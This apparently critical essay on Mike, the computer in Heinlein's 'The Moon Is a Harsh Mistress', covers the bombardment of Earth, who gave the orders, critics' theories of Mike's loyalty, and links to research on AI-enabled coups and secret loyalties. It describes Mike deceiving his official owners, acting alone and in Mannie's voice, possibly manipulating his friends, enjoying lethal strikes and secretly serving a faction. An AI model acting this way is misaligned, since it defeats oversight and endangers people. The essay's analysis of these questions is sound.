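The interceptors do little good. One knocks a rock meant for Lake Michigan off course and wrecks its radio, so Mike can't steer it and it lands in the state of Michigan. In the second strike on North America, they destroy only three rocks and push others aside, and Mannie says the deflected rocks did more harm than if nobody had fired at them. Mike calculates that the warheads were almost certainly exploding too far away. At that distance, an explosion could ruin a bomb's electronics, but it only pushes a rock.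 Dallas defends itself best, stopping or deflecting the first five rocks. Mannie then has Mike redirect rocks from Cheyenne Mountain to Dallas, and the city's defences fail.

### Warnings and picnic baskets

Prof's instructions are to cause maximum "instructive" terror and, if possible, no deaths. The first warning goes out seven hours after the landing. It names places and times, and gives each country until a day before its own strike to denounce the invasion and recognise Luna. Most of the targets are desert, mountain or water. Mike moves some of them to spare the Great Wall of China and the Great Pyramid. The message for people near Norton, Kansas, tells them to keep away from windows and stay indoors for half an hour after the impact.

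The first rocks land on Friday 16 October. Thousands of people have gone to the targets to watch, including whole families with picnic baskets. Mannie puts the dead in North America at about fifty thousand. In India, pilgrims follow a holy man up the target peaks to hold off the rocks by spiritual strength, and the strikes at sea kill fishermen who stayed out. Fewer people die in Europe, where people have had time to see that the rocks hit where the rebels said they would.

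Mannie blames the victims, who had three days' warning, but Earth's news services and the rebels share the fault. The news services called the threat "throwing rice", and a television comedian told viewers that the targets would be the safest places to stand. The rebels helped to draw the crowds by favouring targets near towns, because they wanted spectators to be "shocked and frightened". They had also spent two months sending Earth boasts and invented news, which gave people good reason to doubt their warning. Mike ran projections of almost everything else, but neither he nor anyone around him seems to have foreseen that people would come to look.

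The deaths turn much of Earth against Luna. *The New York Times* calls for the public execution of the rebel government, and North Americans demand hydrogen bombs on the lunar cities. Prof's plan could survive this because it aimed to convince governments that beating Luna would not be worth it, and never depended on sympathy. Still, for two days the bombing makes the worst outcome for the Loonies more likely.

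### Who gives the orders

Mannie and Prof keep the largest decisions, at least formally. Mike makes several serious ones by himself.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Crash the command ship | Mike, alone |
| Start the bombardment | Mannie, as acting head of government, on Mike's advice |
| Drop the spare rocks for Long Island Sound into the Atlantic | Mannie, when Mike gives him eleven seconds to choose |
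| Launch everything at the old catapult before Earth can bomb it | Mike, in Mannie's voice; he tells Mannie afterwards |
| Go ahead with the second strike on North America | Prof, after a unanimous vote |
| Move rocks from Cheyenne Mountain to Dallas | Mannie |

By the time Mannie gives the order to start, Mike has written the announcements, picked out pictures of the dead and made the other preparations in Mannie's voice. Prof is cut off in Hong Kong in Luna, and nobody knows whether the Loonies there have won. Mike puts the chance that they have at 82 percent and advises against waiting. He asks whether Mannie would like to speak the order aloud. Mannie tells Mike to give it for him, in Mannie's voice and on Mannie's authority.

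The elected government has even less say. A minister, Howard Wright, complains that the bombing goes far beyond anything the Cabinet approved. Mannie replies that nobody can slow down a falling rock, and that diverting the next few might kill people in a town that had no warning. This is true, but it doesn't answer Wright's complaint. Mannie threatens to resign unless Prof dismisses Wright, and never sees Wright again.

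Before the second strike on North America, the war cabinet argues over targets. Here Mannie, not Mike, leaves the others almost no time to choose. He stalls by talking at length and deliberately misunderstanding a question about the deadline, then announces that they have just under four minutes before the leading rock, bound for Kansas City, passes the point of no return. They vote to continue.

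### What Mike says he feels

About an hour before the first impacts, Mike asks Mannie to stop talking to him, because working out what Mannie means uses so much of Mike's capacity and he wants to give Mannie "a perfect solution". Mannie takes this to mean that Mike is nervous and wants company, but not conversation.

Mike is delighted when the twelve lights of the grid appear across western North America. He says that the bombing is fun, that he would like to do it every day, and that he now knows what the word "orgasm" refers to. Mannie warns him not to enjoy it too much, since they may never do it again. Mike says he doesn't mind because he has stored the experience and can replay it. He then offers to bet that they will do it again the next day.

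Neither Mike nor Mannie yet knows about the crowds at the targets. Mike's delight at hitting every target resembles his pride in a good joke. The novel records no remark from him about the dead on Earth, even after the news arrives. He does mind losing people on his own side. When an attack kills some of the gunners who protect his radars, Mannie thinks Mike is developing "something like human conscience", because he seems to blame himself for failing to stop six targets at once. Mike admits only to being annoyed.

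### Fighting without Mike

Two warships leave Earth orbit as the first rocks land. Mike expects an attack on his radars and the old catapult, so on Saturday he sends Mannie to the second catapult. The computer there, on loan from a bank, can steer rocks but has no judgment, and Mike calls it his "idiot son". He prints out metres of ready-made programs for it, with an index, including one for destroying Paris.

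That night the first warship knocks out two radars before the gunners bring it down. On Sunday the second ship bombs the old catapult and the Complex before it too crashes. The line to the second catapult goes dead, and Mannie, who is there, doesn't know whether Luna City still exists. Some rocks are already in flight and he has another 23 ready to launch, but no more steel.

Mannie first redirects the rocks already in flight, using Mike's programs, which he has to enter by hand. He retargets every rock bound for an inland site to a coastal city, so he can still spare the city by dropping the rock in the sea until the last few minutes before impact. He hardly dares to use radar, which would give away his position, so volunteers watch the sky by eye and time the enemy ships as they pass in and out of sunlight.

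Stu LaJoie wants to spare Great China, where an official has hinted that his government will talk if the bombing eases. Mannie refuses. The Federated Nations are announcing that Luna is finished, and Mannie thinks the alliance will break only if Luna still looks strong. He lets the last of Mike's rocks fall and then launches his own. The first lands in the sea off Hawaii. He sends ten more towards China's coast and seven towards India's, which leaves him with five rocks.

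Great China recognises Luna and offers to negotiate thirty-seven minutes before the first of the ten rocks is due to hit. India and Egypt follow, and Mannie hurriedly steers the rocks away from their targets. Great China then accepts an armistice for all the major powers. Mannie commands this last stage without Mike, but mostly by choosing among plans that Mike left him.

On the way home Mannie begins to suspect that Prof had always wanted Earth to destroy the old catapult. Its loss spared the cities and will stop grain exports for years, whatever the Loonies decide. He means to ask Mike whether this was part of the plan. In Luna City, Prof tells a cheering crowd that the world has recognised their freedom, and dies in the middle of his speech. Mannie telephones MYCROFTXXX, but the exchange treats it as a number that doesn't exist.

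Mannie can't get to the Complex for several days. The computer looks undamaged and answers typed questions in Loglan, but it doesn't speak to him then or in later years. Bernardo (2022) writes in *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress by Robert A. Heinlein* that the bombing "apparently" destroyed Mike's consciousness. "Apparently" is fair, since Mannie considers several causes and settles on none. Because the machine no longer responds to speech, Mike's voice-locked memories stay locked. They presumably include the records Prof had promised to use to repay the stolen money and the answer to Mannie's question.

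## How readers have explained Mike's loyalty, from 1966 to 2026

Prof questions Mike's loyalty before speaking to him. When Mannie and Wyoh tell him about Mike on 14 May 2075, he remarks that they might as well invite the Warden to their meetings, since Mike is the Warden's computer. He asks why they should expect loyalty from a machine that isn't loyal to its owners. Mannie can only call it "a feeling" and say that he treats Mike as well as he knows how, and Mike does the same for him. Prof agrees to a telephone call, and Mike soon wins him over. Later readers have been less trusting when explaining Mike's loyalty.

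### Budrys: Mike as manipulator

Algis Budrys, a novelist who reviewed books for the magazine *Galaxy Science Fiction*, wrote in 1966 that he had never read a more believable computer character. He also suggested that Mike might be secretly manipulating the humans to improve his own position. That would explain why Mike stops talking to them after the revolution succeeds. In *Galaxy Bookshelf*, Budrys (1968) repeated the idea and added that every reviewer, himself included, should have said Mike was the protagonist.

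Heinlein gives this reading some support. Mannie warns on the first page or two that Mike "wasn't completely honest". On the night Mike meets Wyoh, they and Mannie compare opinions on a hundred jokes, and Mike sides with her every time she and Mannie disagree. Mannie wonders whether Mike means it, wants her to like him, or is playing a joke on Mannie, but he doesn't ask. While Mannie sleeps, Mike becomes "Michelle" for Wyoh, with a French accent, a different manner and a private telephone number. The next day Prof asks how Mike knew who he was. Mike won't say, but he drops Mannie a hint that would let Prof think Mike had identified him by his breathing and heartbeat. Mike had actually learned who Prof was while doing a confidential job for Mannie.

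Mike also controls what his friends know. They can't check his forecast that the revolution has one chance in seven of succeeding, which is just good enough to recruit Mannie, whose limit was one in ten. Mannie had named that limit in a hotel room with a telephone. A suspicious reader could reasonably note that Mike might have listened through it, though the novel never suggests that he did.

Mike's later forecasts suggest that he didn't invent a figure to recruit Mannie. By spring 2076 he is volunteering that they have one chance in thirteen, which is worse than Mannie's limit and could have made him quit. Mannie was deeply involved by then and might have stayed anyway, so this doesn't prove that Mike was honest, but it is easier to explain if he was.

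It is also hard to see what Mike would gain under Budrys's theory. He already runs most of Luna, the war brings bombs down on the Complex, and independence leaves him with much the same work. His silence also comes too early for a schemer, who would surely have waited to find out whether he had won. Mannie loses contact with him when the bombs fall, before any major power has recognised Luna.

A milder version of the theory fits better. Mike is lonely, and a conspiracy gives three people a reason to telephone him every day and brings him an audience for his poems and pranks. He may well have encouraged it for those reasons, and he could still have been fond of his friends.

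Heinlein's other books make it less likely that Mike is a hidden villain. In the Heinlein Society's *Beware the stobor* (2005), an online discussion among fans, one contributor points out that Heinlein never wrote about robots taking over the world. Another calls Mike the first of Heinlein's intelligent computers and lists Minerva, Gay Deceiver and Dora as later ones. But this book could be an exception, and readers know Mike only through Mannie, who likes him.

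Readers can accept Budrys's point about the protagonist without believing in a plot. Mike does more than anyone else to bring about the revolution. But Mannie tells the story, makes several of the biggest decisions and finishes the war without Mike.

### Easterbrook and Bourget: Mike as Prof's instrument

Two later critics thought Prof was in control. Neil Easterbrook argued in 1997 that the novel's libertarian ideals soon give way to authoritarian rule. As Campbell summarises him, Prof reaches Mike through Mannie and uses Mike's powers to manipulate the Loonies, who believe they are supporting a popular movement when Prof is running it from the top. Jason Bourget wrote in 2008 that Adam Selene is a "mere receptacle" for Prof's beliefs and ambitions.

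Prof gives these readers plenty of evidence. He tells Mannie that he and Adam have talked at length about how to "determine the will of the people", and "determine" can mean either to discover something or to decide it. The rigged Congress and the election suggest he meant the second. In the last chapter Mannie says that Prof became fascinated by what a big, smart computer could do to shape the future, and lost track of things closer to home.

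But Prof doesn't seek Mike out. Wyoh suggests asking Mike for the odds and is the first to propose him as chairman. Mike also makes serious decisions without orders from Prof, such as crashing the command ship.

Adam Selene is also more than Prof's mouthpiece. Mike publishes a poem called "Home" under Adam's name in the magazine *Moonglow*. In it, a dying convict realises that he has come to love Luna and that life there was worth even the many wardens he endured. The poem helps the cause, but Campbell is right that it also shows Mike imagining somebody else's feelings. Campbell adds that Prof writes no poetry and tells no jokes.

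Campbell also argues that Prof is a poor dictator, because independent Luna ends up with an ordinary parliament and little of his philosophy. This is a weaker reply to Easterbrook. Prof dies and Mike falls silent just as the war ends, so what the politicians do afterwards is little evidence of how much the pair controlled before.

Neither critic's account, as Campbell reports it, explains why Mike cooperates. Prof can't program Mike to commit sabotage, so if he is using Mike, he is relying on a loyalty that Mike already feels.

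### Campbell: Mike as a neglected friend

Campbell tries to explain that loyalty by comparing Mike with Ma'adh, the computer in *The Blue Flood*, a 1976 novel by the Moroccan writer Aḥmad 'Abd al-Salām al-Baqqāli. Scientists at a secret desert base build Ma'adh to store and analyse human knowledge. They ask him scientific questions but never gossip or joke with him. He becomes conscious, decides that people are too irrational to keep, and plans to kill them with radioactive dust and replace them with children he is raising in artificial wombs. The hero stops him by persuading him to switch himself off as a kind of drug trip.

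Campbell attributes the difference to contact with people. People talk to Mike in English, a language full of double meanings, and he learns to joke, flirt and take an interest in Mannie's family. Campbell thinks a mind becomes benevolent towards the community it grows up in, but comes to despise people if they keep it apart.

Campbell overstates the role of English when he makes it the main cause of Mike's awakening. Mannie attributes the awakening to the number of connections in Mike's hardware, and says that the Authority taught Mike English mainly for translation. Mike was already awake when Mannie began chatting with him. Conversation explains much better whom Mike likes. He calls the people who never talk to him stupid, and he is eager to please the three who do.

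Mike shows little benevolence beyond his loyalty to his friends. Campbell says that Mannie, by teaching Mike what is funny, teaches him not to hurt people. But Mannie's only objection to more absurd pay cheques was that the joke would go stale, and Mike's delight in the bombing hardly suggests that he learned to care about strangers.

Campbell argues that Mike gives his help freely while his friends Mannie, Wyoh and Prof treat him as a tool. They never tell anyone else that Adam Selene is a computer, and nobody proposes a bill of rights for him. After independence frees the Loonies, Mike is left running the sewage system, as "the last prisoner on the Moon". When Adam's supposed body lies in state, Mike listens to every speech. Mannie calls this conceit, but Campbell thinks Mike is mourning his best chance of being human.

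Mannie has mixed motives. He expects to earn money from Mike's pranks, and he admits that his success as a repairman depends on staying friendly with Mike. But when Wyoh proposes blowing Mike up, Mannie tells her he would kill her first, partly because he thinks Mike is unique and sees no reason why he shouldn't live for ever. Secrecy protects Mike as well as the revolution, because anyone who knew what he was doing could try to destroy him, as Wyoh's first reaction shows. Mike's friends had no chance to give him rights after the victory, because he had stopped answering by then.

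### Why Mike stops talking

Campbell believes Mike can still speak but refuses to because his friends never treated him as an equal. Mannie considers several other explanations for Mike's silence in the last chapter. None of them, including Campbell's, fits everything in the novel.

| Explanation | Who suggests it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The bombing left too few connections for consciousness | Mannie | Engineers repaired the machine long ago |
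| Moving some of his functions elsewhere "killed" him | Mannie | Mannie doesn't say how it would have done so |
| He is hiding in terror | Mannie, who rejects it | Mannie says that Mike was never afraid |
| He had what he wanted from the humans | Budrys | Contact breaks off before victory |
| He is refusing to speak to false friends | Campbell | The novel shows no quarrel, and he ignores Wyoh too |

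Mannie may dismiss fear as an explanation too quickly, since he had thought Mike was nervous just before the first rocks landed. He may also expect too much of the repairs, which would restore the number of connections but not necessarily the pattern that made Mike who he was. Physical damage is therefore the simplest explanation, although it doesn't explain why no new mind has awakened in the repaired machine.

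Campbell's theory explains why the repairs made no difference. But it requires Mike to abandon people he has called his only friends, without a word of complaint, when they most need him. Mannie first says that Mike is as dead as Prof, then that he can't really be dead and is only lost. He sometimes wakes at night thinking he has heard Mike whisper, but he hasn't dared to try the old number for a long time.

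Heinlein returned to Mike in *The Cat Who Walks Through Walls* (1985). Hazel, the twelve-year-old who led the children during the revolution, now works for an organisation that travels through time, and she joins a raid on Luna to recover Mike's memories and programs. The raid makes sense only if the bombing left something of him to recover. But Heinlein wrote this novel nineteen years later, and its story moves between many universes, so it is weak evidence of what he intended in 1966.

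### Loyal to whom?

In 2026, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published an essay for the novel's sixtieth anniversary. The essay praises Heinlein for showing the rebels' "unsettling dependence" on Mike. It also compares talking to Mike with using a modern chatbot, because Mike and chatbots are both highly competent but startlingly lack common sense.

Companies that build chatbots try to train them to behave well, but nobody did this for Mike. Such training is part of AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system's aims and conduct fit what people want or ought to want. Mannie says that Mike does what people ask because his makers built him that way, but that he makes his own decisions and nobody controls him. Mike has no loyalty to the Warden. If Mannie wanted to disrupt the telephones, he would talk it over with Mike, who might do it if he found it funny.

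On this reading, Mike is aligned with three people. He keeps their secrets, warns them of danger and fights for them, while everyone else gets only what those three think to ask for on their behalf.

His first conversation with Wyoh shows how this works. Mike keeps records under contract for a maternity clinic in Hong Kong in Luna. As soon as he hears her name, he searches them and studies ninety-six medical photographs of her. She is embarrassed, so he apologises and offers to erase his copies and block his own access to the originals. She lets him keep them but tells him not to show them to Mannie. Mike hesitates for at least four seconds, then asks Mannie whether to accept the instruction. Mannie says yes, and Mike keeps his word when Mannie suggests printing one anyway.

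Mike is considerate here only because he wants Wyoh to be his friend. He makes no such offer to the clinic's other patients, whose files he could search just as easily. He also won't protect Wyoh's privacy from Mannie without asking his permission first.

Mannie wins Mike's friendship by visiting, talking and taking his jokes seriously, none of which requires good character, so a worse person might have befriended Mike first. The Warden occasionally brings important visitors to see the machines but never speaks to Mike. The Authority's own programmers sit in an outer room and go in only when an alarm shows a fault. If one of them had been bored and friendly, Mike might have befriended someone loyal to the Warden instead.

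If Mike's friend had been Alvarez, the security chief, a conspiracy would have had little chance with Mike listening to every telephone for him. Little in the novel suggests that Mike would have found Alvarez cruel and turned against him. Mike asks that his friends not be stupid, and he sulks if they laugh at his mistakes, but he never asks whether they are good.

### Secret loyalties and coups

Researchers now study a similar danger in real AI systems. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only them. Somebody could give widely used systems a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve particular people against those the systems officially serve. Or a few people could keep the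 most powerful systems for themselves. Banerjee's *Secretly Loyal AIs* builds on this work and argues that people underrate the risk of secret loyalties.

Davidson and his colleagues were writing about real governments and companies, so their ideas apply to Mike only by analogy, though the analogy is close in some respects. Mike officially works for the Authority while secretly working for its enemies, and only three people can use his full abilities. The Authority has no independent way to discover what he is doing because he keeps its records.

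Mike's loyalty has a different origin from the kind Forethought is mainly concerned with, which people deliberately build into a system, for example by tampering with its training. Inspecting how engineers made the system might reveal that kind, but it would not have revealed Mike's, because he became attached to Mannie through conversation after years of service. To catch him, the Authority would have had to check what he did against records he didn't keep.

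Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, addresses the same danger. Anthropic reasons that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to help them, and that those helpers could refuse. AI systems could remove that check by doing the work instead. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to refuse to help with such efforts, as a soldier or official might, even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair and whether those in power remain accountable and act openly. Anthropic also tells Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight of AI.

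Mike removes much of this check in Luna. A human bookkeeper might have reported the thefts from the banks, and a human telephone operator might have refused to spread the false story of a massacre. The rebels still needed thousands of party members and the crowds who fought the guards, any of whom could have stayed at home. But many acted on what Mike told them, so they didn't know what they were agreeing to.

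By Anthropic's standards, the rebels fail on openness throughout. The Authority does badly too, because it rules the Loonies without answering to them. If Mike had refused to help either side seize or keep power by force, the Authority would have stayed in charge and the famine would still have been coming. Simply obeying his owners would have meant helping them hunt down the people trying to prevent it.
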